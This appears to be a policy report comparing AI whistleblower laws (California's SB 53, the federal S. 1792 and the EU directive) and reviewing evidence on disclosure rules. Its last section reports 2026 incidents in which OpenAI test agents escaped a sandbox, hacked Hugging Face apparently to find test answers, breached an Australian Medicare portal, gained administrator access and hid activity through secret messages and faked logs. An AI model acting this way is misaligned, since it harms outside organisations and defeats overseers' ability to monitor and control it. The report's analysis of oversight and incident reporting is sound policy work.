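Suppose an engineer discovers that a model, with a little coaxing, gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives and using them in a terrorist attack, and her managers shelve the finding. The danger falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, no matter how many people might die, because conventional explosives are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a human terrorist would be in charge of the attack. LawAI used this case to criticise an early draft of the bill, and the final text has the same gap.

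The definition also excludes other serious dangers. A risk of 49 deaths falls below its threshold. It covers a devastating cyberattack that a model launches on its own, but not one that a model launches on a person's orders. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that the definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, which she notes once included the atomic tests in Nevada.

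A high threshold makes some sense for deciding which companies must write safety frameworks, since writing one costs money and small risks don't justify it, but much less for deciding who may speak to the authorities. An engineer who has seen one alarming test result usually can't say whether the death toll would be 20 or 2,000, and she would want an investigator to find out. According to LawAI, no other state sets a minimum number of deaths, and New York's law covers significant harm to a single person.

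Luskin and LawAI disagree about how sure an employee must be to be protected under SB 53. Luskin reads the law as requiring more than a good-faith concern, because the employee would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material. LawAI calls "reasonable cause to believe" a standard that favours whistleblowers. LawAI's reading seems closer to the text, since the employee can be wrong about the danger and still be protected. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets every part of the definition, including the number of victims, so Luskin's practical worry still applies.

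S. 1792 sets no minimum number of deaths. It protects reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Congress took the phrase from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have had decades to interpret it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks and roads around Washington less safe, and the government dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and agreed with her that the danger was serious enough. She got her job back in 2011. A shortage of traffic patrols met the standard despite being far from a catastrophe, so the engineer with the explosives finding would have a good chance of meeting it too.

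S. 1792 has a small flaw in that it covers a failure to respond to a danger rather than the danger itself. If an engineer went to the government on the day of the test, her employer could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. Her reasonable belief that the company was going to ignore the problem might be enough to protect her, but the drafters could remove the doubt by covering the danger directly.

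The bill is also stronger than SB 53 on theft. It protects anyone who reports a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, even if no theft has happened. An engineer who sees that a foreign intelligence service could copy her company's best model can report the weakness before anyone is harmed.

Under the EU directive, the engineer would have to point to a breach of the AI Act or to conduct that defeats its purpose. This may be less restrictive than California's old law, because the AI Act gives developers of the most capable models a broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious test result may itself breach that duty. In California, the engineer would similarly have a breach to point to if the company broke a promise in its published framework to block advice on explosives.

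### The employee who goes to a journalist

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects a report to the press. LawAI notes that California's rules do not explicitly protect public disclosure, even if the danger is imminent. S. 1792 covers reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company. In this respect, the bill protects less than the law for federal employees, which protected Chambers even though she had spoken to a newspaper.

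Caution about disclosures to the press is reasonable, because journalists have no secure system for storing instructions for a biological weapon, and a company can't make a method for getting around a safeguard secret again once a newspaper has published it. But an employee who follows the rules and reports to an official could reach one who can do nothing. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company is dangerous but law-abiding, according to LawAI, and no federal authority has established that it has jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. Press coverage, by contrast, made OpenAI drop its exit agreements in 2024.

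The EU directive offers a compromise. An employee may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. This is close to what the thirteen signers of the 2024 open letter asked for, and the deadline gives officials a reason to act on reports.

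California's list of official recipients has odd gaps. AI companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who warns that office about a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. To be protected, she must report to the attorney general or a "federal authority" instead, and it is unclear whether that term includes a member of Congress. If she reports to the wrong recipient, she may lose her protection.

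SB 53 does better with reports made inside the company. Every large frontier developer must run a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and must update the person who made the report each month. It must also brief its officers and directors on these reports every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses, so a middle manager can't easily keep a warning from reaching them.

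In practice, though, anonymity may offer little protection. If only five people saw a test result, the company can guess who reported it, and LawAI observes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from finding out. The law also lets an employee use the reporting channel if she acts in good faith, but gives her a claim for retaliation only if she had reasonable cause. So an employee who reported an honest hunch could have used the channel properly and still have no claim if her manager identified her and retaliated. The EU directive requires those who handle a report to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, and the EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

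### The dismissal with another explanation

Employers seldom give an employee's report of a danger as the reason for dismissal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. They rely on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, which identified the product as "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting for sexual content. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. She denies having discriminated against anyone.

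Outsiders can't tell who is right. The timing is suspicious, but a safety executive can also commit misconduct, and a company must be able to fire her if she does. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation. Modern whistleblower laws try to solve this by requiring the employee to prove only part of the case.

California law and S. 1792 both split the burden of proof. The employee must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, and a gap of only a few weeks between the two is useful evidence. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under a financial whistleblower law with the same test, an employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The EU directive goes a little further.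 Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the report caused the harm.

Under the American test, OpenAI would probably win if it had a well-documented complaint from the male employee and had dismissed other people for similar conduct, but would probably lose if its investigation had started only after she objected to the launch. Those facts are in OpenAI's files, which a court could order it to hand over.

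But a generous burden of proof would help the executive little without a broader definition of what she may report, because she would first have to show that the law protected what she said. Harm to children from sexual content is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. California's general statute would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that she was reporting a breach of some law. S. 1792 would give her a better argument, since a danger to children could well be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

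### What the employee stands to lose

An employee who is deciding whether to speak will think about the money, and at an AI company most of the money may be in equity. Here is an illustrative example with invented probabilities. An employee holds $2 million in equity, roughly the top of the press estimates of what Daniel Kokotajlo risked in 2024. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the company will retaliate by taking all of it, and a 5% chance that she would then get it back. Her expected loss is:

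$2 million × 0.60 × (1 − 0.05) = $1.14 million

A better law can reduce this by making her more likely to recover the equity, for example by shifting the burden of proof and letting her sue in open court. Managers may also retaliate less often once they expect to lose such cases.

| Situation | Chance of retaliation | Chance of recovery | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection | 60% | 5% | $1.14 million |
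| Employee has an even chance of recovery | 60% | 50% | $600,000 |
| Managers also retaliate half as often | 30% | 50% | $300,000 |

Even the last figure is a lot to ask someone to pay for helping the public, and it doesn't include legal fees, years of stress or the difficulty of finding another job in a small industry. Some people will still speak up whatever the consequences, but the law matters most for those who are undecided.

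S. 1792 would award twice the employee's lost pay, with interest. Suppose the same employee also loses $1 million in salary. Doubling it gives her an extra $1 million if she wins. If she has a 60% chance of facing retaliation and a 50% chance of recovering the money if she does, the expected value of that extra $1 million is $300,000. If her chance of recovery is 5%, it is only $30,000. A generous award does little for people who expect to lose. The bill also doesn't specify whether equity counts as pay, so she might recover the value of her lost equity only once, as ordinary damages.

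The bill also covers former employees and forbids discrimination in the conditions of employment *or post-employment*. This might stop an AI company from excluding a former employee from its share sales, as OpenAI threatened to do in 2024.

California's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation. If the company in the example had to pay the employee $10,000 each time it retaliated, her expected loss would fall from $1.14 million to $1.134 million. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is less than 0.002% of that revenue. SB 53 lets a court fine such a company up to $1 million for hiding an incident, which is 100 times the maximum penalty for retaliation.

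A lawsuit threatens the company more than the penalty does, but how much more is unclear. Luskin complains that SB 53 provides for legal fees but does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. LawAI believes that a whistleblower could recover damages under California's existing rules, and a court will have to decide. SB 53 does let an employee ask a judge for a quick order to stop the retaliation, and the order stays in force while the employer appeals. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees. For someone with rent to pay, a quick order may be worth more than damages several years later. Under S. 1792, an employee would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days.

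Rewards could turn the expected loss into a gain. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. None of the AI laws discussed here offers anything similar, and copying the SEC's formula would achieve little while AI fines are so low. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, much less than the $1.14 million that the employee in the example expects to lose. Whistleblowers would also get nothing for warning about a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share.

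### What companies can still ask employees to sign

A law that protects reports does little for an employee who thinks she has signed away the right to make them. The sponsors of S. 1792 gave this problem as a main reason for the bill. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging current and former employees from taking concerns to the federal government.

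Under S. 1792, no contract can waive the bill's protections or force an employee into arbitration, a private process in which the evidence may never become public. SB 53 lets companies require arbitration, according to Luskin. In a case like the OpenAI executive's, arbitration could prevent anyone outside the company from learning which explanation was true.

SB 53 is also tougher because it forbids a developer to enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. S. 1792 only makes such a clause unenforceable, so a company could leave it in the paperwork without breaking the law. An employee with seven days to sign her exit papers might not know she can ignore it. LawAI considers making these clauses unenforceable less controversial than banning them, which may be why senators from both parties chose that option.

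### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

AI companies have reasonable objections to a very broad law. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could hire a competitor's engineer and obtain the competitor's secrets. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Criminals or hostile governments could also learn from a leaked report how to reproduce a dangerous capability.

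Most of this risk comes from who receives the report rather than what it contains. LawAI therefore suggests protecting a wide range of concerns but, if companies fear for their secrets, protecting only reports made to a government office equipped to keep them safe. An employee could then report the explosives finding in full without a competitor or terrorist seeing it. The office would need technical staff and secure storage. S. 1792 doesn't create such an office, and the US has no AI regulator, so employees would have to work out for themselves who the "appropriate regulatory official" is.

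Trade secret law creates a further problem. Its exemption for confidential reports to officials covers only suspected violations of law, and S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act". If an employee reported a danger that broke no law and included confidential test results, the company's lawyers might argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the bill did not apply. A court might well reject that argument, especially as the bill is meant for such reports, but one sentence extending the trade secret exemption to reports of danger would remove the risk. The EU directive already treats a disclosure of trade secrets as lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions.

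Companies also fear mistaken reports. An employee may see one frightening result and not know that a colleague has already fixed the problem. Requiring a reasonable belief filters out wild guesses, and an internal channel lets someone with more information correct an honest mistake before it reaches the government. SB 53 lets employees take concerns to colleagues with the authority to investigate, who may be best able to judge them. Companies can also prevent many mistaken reports by being more open with employees. LawAI notes that if a company tells its staff it has reported an incident, they have no reason to report it again.

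Requiring employees to report to the company first would reduce mistakes further, but would also warn a dishonest employer and give it time to build a case against the employee. California's law, S. 1792 and the EU directive all let employees go straight to the authorities.

### The companies' own policies

For most employees, the company's internal policy matters before any statute does, because it sets out whom to contact and what will happen next. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

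SB 53 has since required large developers to have an internal reporting process, but they don't have to publish the policy, and the process need only be "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could meet this standard with a channel run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be accused in a report. Outsiders could spot either problem in a published policy, but if the policy is private, an employee may discover the problem only after sending her report.

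## Evidence that disclosure and whistleblowing change conduct

It is too early to measure whether AI transparency rules make AI safer, because the first of them took effect only in August 2025. But economists have studied older laws on disclosure and whistleblowing. American factories have reported their toxic emissions since the late 1980s, restaurants in Los Angeles County have posted hygiene grades since 1998, and a 2010 law lets the SEC give whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. Some of the most impressive effects found in these studies turned out to be smaller when other people checked them.

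### Toxic emissions

In 1986 Congress required manufacturers to report each year how many pounds of certain chemicals each of their factories released. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law doesn't limit releases, and most of those it covers are legal. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, report that releases nevertheless fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999.

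The timing suggests that publicity contributed to the decline. Reported releases fell by 37% in the first five years and by only 10% in the next five. The annual reports led to lists of the top polluters, and the executives who acted wanted mainly to be off the list by the following year. So they favoured quick fixes, such as new cleaning procedures and simple chemical substitutions, and left the harder changes for later.

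But a factory could get off the list without polluting less. Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and could choose how to estimate. They could also relabel an activity so that they no longer had to report it. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to such changes on paper. These changes could also raise reported emissions. When the pulp and paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

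Reporting thresholds could also make pollution appear to fall more than it did. A factory generally did not have to report a chemical if it used 10,000 pounds or less of it in a year. If a factory that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000 pounds trims its use to 9,900, its reported releases fall to zero, although nearly all of the pollution continues. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that non-reporting because of thresholds could explain up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. She also found that rankings that sort factories into four groups could be wrong up to 45% of the time.

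Readings from the EPA's own air monitors did not always fall as much as the emissions that companies reported. The companies' reports may have become more accurate since then. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that they had for at least lead.

Even the real reductions had several causes. Releases into the air fell by 61%, but the Clean Air Act of 1990 had introduced new controls on toxic air emissions. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the reduction in discharges to rivers and other surface water. One of them closed, one cut production because demand fell, and one installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA. Linda Bui, an economist who studied petroleum refineries, concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause.

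On the other hand, disclosure helped bring about the Clean Air Act itself. In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and he later recalled companies denouncing the figure as paranoia. The companies' own first reports totaled 2.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller write that these figures added momentum to the debate over new laws, so disclosure deserves some of the credit that researchers give to regulation. Home buyers also seem to have noticed the data. When the inventory expanded in 1998 to cover power plants and other industries, median house prices in the affected areas fell by 2–3%, according to *Toxic Assets* (2012).

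The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by much less than 46%, and nobody knows exactly how much. It also measured releases in pounds, without accounting for how toxic they were. A company could improve its figures by replacing a listed chemical with an equally poisonous unlisted one.

Another set of environmental rules is closer to the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted "management-based" rules, which require factories to plan how to control toxic chemicals but largely let them decide what the plan contains. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared just over 31,000 factories and found that those under such rules cut their releases more and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. This suggests that companies may behave better when they have to write their own plans. However, the comparison again relied on releases that the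 factories reported themselves.

Self-reported figures can also mislead in the opposite direction. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* studied programmes that helped state regulators monitor factories and found that reported releases could rise or fall depending on whether regulators could verify them. If AI companies report more incidents after a new law takes effect, they may have become more honest rather than more careless.

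### Hygiene grades and surgeons' report cards

The evidence for Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades, the model case in *Full Disclosure*, used to look much stronger. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Restaurants also had a reason to improve, since Jin and Leslie found that revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell 1% at those with a C, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003.

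These findings influenced policy beyond California. Nearly 30 places, including New York City and South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result on illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

Jin and Leslie could not simply compare Los Angeles before and after 1998, because food poisoning might have been falling everywhere. They therefore used the rest of California as one comparison group, and patients with digestive illnesses unrelated to food, such as ulcers, as another. In outline, the calculation was:

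effect of grades = (change in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California, for food-related illness) − (the same difference, for other digestive illness)

This comparison works only if Los Angeles and the rest of California would have followed the same trend without the grades. The original study covered only 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and found that Los Angeles and the rest of the state had followed different trends. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history, which peaked in 1994, hit Southern California, including Los Angeles, but not Northern California. By 1998, Los Angeles was still recovering from an outbreak that had not affected much of its comparison group.

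As a check, Ho and colleagues ran the original calculation on the other counties of Southern California, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found practically the same "effect". *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), published later that year, reports a version of the calculation in which admissions appear to fall by about 27% both where Los Angeles made grades compulsory and in the neighbouring counties.

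In reply, Jin and Leslie agreed that one of their assumptions about trends might be wrong, and that results without it were more trustworthy. They also agreed that admissions in Los Angeles and its neighbours were similar even after the grades were introduced, but suggested that the grades might also have benefited nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho think this very unlikely, because Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and admissions fell just as quickly in the neighbouring counties as in Los Angeles, where inspectors still needed time to visit over 20,000 restaurants. The main source of the outbreak seems to have been a single large egg ranch, and egg producers adopted stricter safety measures afterwards.

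Handan-Nader and Ho have the stronger argument in this exchange. But the findings on hygiene scores and customers still stand, because they and Ashwood did not re-examine them. Grades may well have changed how restaurants prepared for inspections and where people ate, without a detectable effect on how many people got sick.

Other disclosure rules have also had modest results, and in one case apparently harmful ones. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing-home ratings made patients only slightly more likely to choose better homes. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of heart-bypass patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere. Hospitals could lower their death rates by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. The study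 found signs that they turned patients away, that sicker patients fared worse as a result, and that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

### Who uncovers fraud

One argument for protecting whistleblowers is that official watchdogs miss a lot of misconduct. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry-specific regulators each exposed 13%.

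In 82% of cases with a publicly named employee, the employee said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities as a result of exposing the fraud. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers from fraudsters, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. But health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also covered only frauds that had been discovered, so it cannot show what share of all frauds employees expose.

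There is some evidence that whistleblowing makes companies more honest in future, as well as exposing individual frauds. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) examined retaliation complaints that employees had filed with the federal government. In the years after a complaint, companies became less likely to misreport their finances than similar companies without one. Part of the improvement might have happened anyway, if employees tend to complain when a company is at its worst.

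Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, avoided that problem by studying the 2010 law that created the SEC's rewards. Some companies already faced similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the federal law changed less for them. Berger and Lee found that accounting fraud became less likely at the companies for which the rewards were new, compared with the others. This is probably the best evidence that a whistleblower law can change conduct before anyone reports anything, but it concerns rewards, which SB 53 does not offer.

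### What the SEC's rewards have achieved

The SEC's own figures mostly describe its whistleblower program's activity. It paid whistleblowers over $255 million in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen, and over $60 million in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports a latest total of over $158 million, in 65 awards. A few very large cases drive these swings. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million, more than a third of the year's total.

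The number of tips is just as hard to interpret. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000, up from about 25,000 the year before. But the same two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and over 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Without them, tips rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000, a much bigger increase than in the totals.

Few tips lead to a payment. In 2025 the SEC paid 48 people and turned down claims from 275. Some useful whistleblowers also get nothing. One helped SEC staff understand complicated transactions and find key witnesses, but had received no money by the end of the case because the SEC had not collected any.

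None of this proves that fraud has declined. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion. Companies might be behaving better, or the agency might be pursuing fewer of them. Its leaders say they don't judge success by such counts. Still, awards depend on enforcement, so a long decline would eventually leave less money for whistleblowers.

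### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to find out what whistleblowers think, which fraud statistics reveal little about, to inform AI policy. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and one on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and 73% were in the United States. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to collect 58 facts about each. Where they could not establish a fact for every whistleblower, they gave a range.

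At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half first took their concern to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually took it outside.

At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers had moral motives, but at least a third also had a grudge and 27% had a financial motive. Rewards may still be useful despite the low figure for money, because only four used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

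Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The most common kinds were harassment and unfair dismissal, and at least 13% received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43–57%, although it helped the careers of 17–30%. Many had hesitated beforehand, and a law against retaliation addresses only one of their reasons. At least 43% feared retaliation, but at least 47% worried about what other people would think of them, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

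Just four people, or 13%, tried to stay anonymous. All four managed it at first, but two of them were later identified.

Beri and Baker warn that their sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing something and became well known for it. It leaves out those who reported a problem and got nowhere, and those who kept quiet. Choosing at random from the lists cannot fix this, because the lists are selective. The figure for anonymity is almost certainly too low, since anonymous whistleblowers are unlikely to become well known. The figure for retaliation could be too high, because retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, or too low, because the people with most to fear may never have spoken. Even without these biases, a sample of only 30 cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

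Whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as altruists, which makes the result on motives look more fragile than it is. To guard against this, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and left a motive blank when they were unsure. They also cite an earlier study of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers, all of whom stood to gain financially. The top three motives in that study were integrity, justice and altruism, and half of the whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems.

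### What carries over to AI

The finding that insiders uncover wrongdoing should apply well to AI companies. Auditors and the SEC missed most corporate frauds even though companies must keep accounts in a standard form and the SEC can demand to see them. California officials have no comparable access to an AI company's tests, so they probably depend on employees even more. The finding that employees go to managers first also seems to apply, since the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring took their concern to executives.

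Measuring the benefit will be much harder. Researchers could count pounds of chemicals and hospital admissions, but SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes from ever happening. If none occurs in the next ten years, the law may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along. Rare events are hard to study even when they do happen. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that food-related admissions varied so much that the trial would struggle to detect even a 20% reduction.

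There are also too few companies for a good comparison. Nearly 21,000 factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory in 1999, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Most of them face the same laws in California and Europe, so there is no obvious group of similar companies without such rules. Researchers will have to rely on narrower questions, such as whether a company added a safeguard or delayed a release after outside criticism.

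A small industry does have one advantage, because a few journalists and researchers can read every framework and risk report that the leading AI companies publish. If disclosure changes the behaviour of even two or three companies, it has changed much of the industry. Pollution was similarly concentrated, with 50 factories responsible for 31% of the releases that manufacturers reported in 1999.

However, those readers lack an agreed measure of safety. Reporters could rank polluters confidently because a pound of lead is the same everywhere, but AI companies choose many of their own tests, so nobody can rank them as confidently. An AI company could also improve its ranking by avoiding the tests its model is most likely to fail, which SB 53 permits, just as surgeons could improve their scores by avoiding difficult patients.

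Whistleblowers in AI are also more exposed than most of those in Beri and Baker's sample, where the median organisation had about 38,000 employees. AI companies are far smaller, and few of their staff work on any one safety test. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences. Whistleblowers can also lose enormous sums of money. Beri and Baker note that, according to Sam Altman, Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

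Such losses make it hard to copy the SEC's rewards while fines are low. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would not meet the SEC's threshold for paying a reward. For the employee in the earlier example, who expected to lose $1.14 million by speaking, a 30% reward would cover the loss only if the fine were at least $3.8 million and she were certain that her report would lead to it. If she thought the chance was one in ten, the fine would have to be at least $38 million.

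Beri and Baker therefore recommend penalties large enough to cancel out what a company could gain by breaking the law. If the penalties alone do not offer whistleblowers enough, they recommend giving them a larger share than the SEC pays. They caution that companies might cite a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits.

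## How California's law performed when incidents happened

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure how well they hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days in July 2026 and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

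Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that the company went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. California officials don't think SB 53 required OpenAI to tell them anything. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

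### The four clauses

A company has to report only a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines in four clauses. Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with each clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and three clearly don't fit.

| Clause | The July attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury | No known theft of a frontier model's weights, and no injuries | No |
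| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Damage far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents concealed some of their activity | Disputed |

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators added the third clause's condition about death or bodily injury by amendment. Without that condition, the clause would have covered the attack, and OpenAI would probably have had to report any loss of control.

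An incident must meet all three parts of the fourth clause. The first requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, when METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

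Second, the deception must have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to make agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The third part is the hardest to meet, because the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because it caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for harm. But SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight under catastrophic risk, and Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

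Snow's answer therefore looks more certain than the text allows. He also gave it before METR and OpenAI had published their detailed findings. Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition itself creates this problem, because nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer without the information that an incident report is supposed to provide.

### What a report would have added

A report on the July attack would have been confidential, and officials might not have learned much from it. Arnold and Llerena say the law requires little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI also published its voluntary statement sooner than a 15-day legal deadline would have required.

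An earlier report might have been more useful. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. If SB 53 had covered losses of control that hurt nobody, OpenAI would have had to report those escapes by about mid-June, weeks before the attack. The emergency office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, but if it had asked how the company was containing its models, executives would have had to answer or visibly refuse.

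The office might also have learned of the escapes from OpenAI's regular summaries on internal models, but those summaries are secret, so outsiders can't know whether OpenAI mentioned the escapes in them.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition word for word, according to Arnold and Llerena, so their laws will have the same gap. New York may be able to narrow it sooner, since its regulator can write rules.

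### Incidents that came out months later

The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim noticed it. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

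The delay could mean that OpenAI took months to discover what its agent had done, which would be a monitoring failure, or that it knew and did not tell the Australians. SB 53 would probably not have helped in either case, because the breach is not known to have hurt anyone and the law requires reports to officials, not to the organisations a model has broken into.

OpenAI now lists such cases on a web page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). By mid-November the public total was 27. But Xinhua reports that by then OpenAI had told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

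OpenAI may not have hidden the two-thirds of its incidents missing from the web page, because the page is about harm to third parties and some of the 80 may never have left OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one case in which agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. Still, a state that wants to prevent the next attack would want to know about near misses too, and SB 53 did not produce the figure of 80, which investigators got by asking.

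### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

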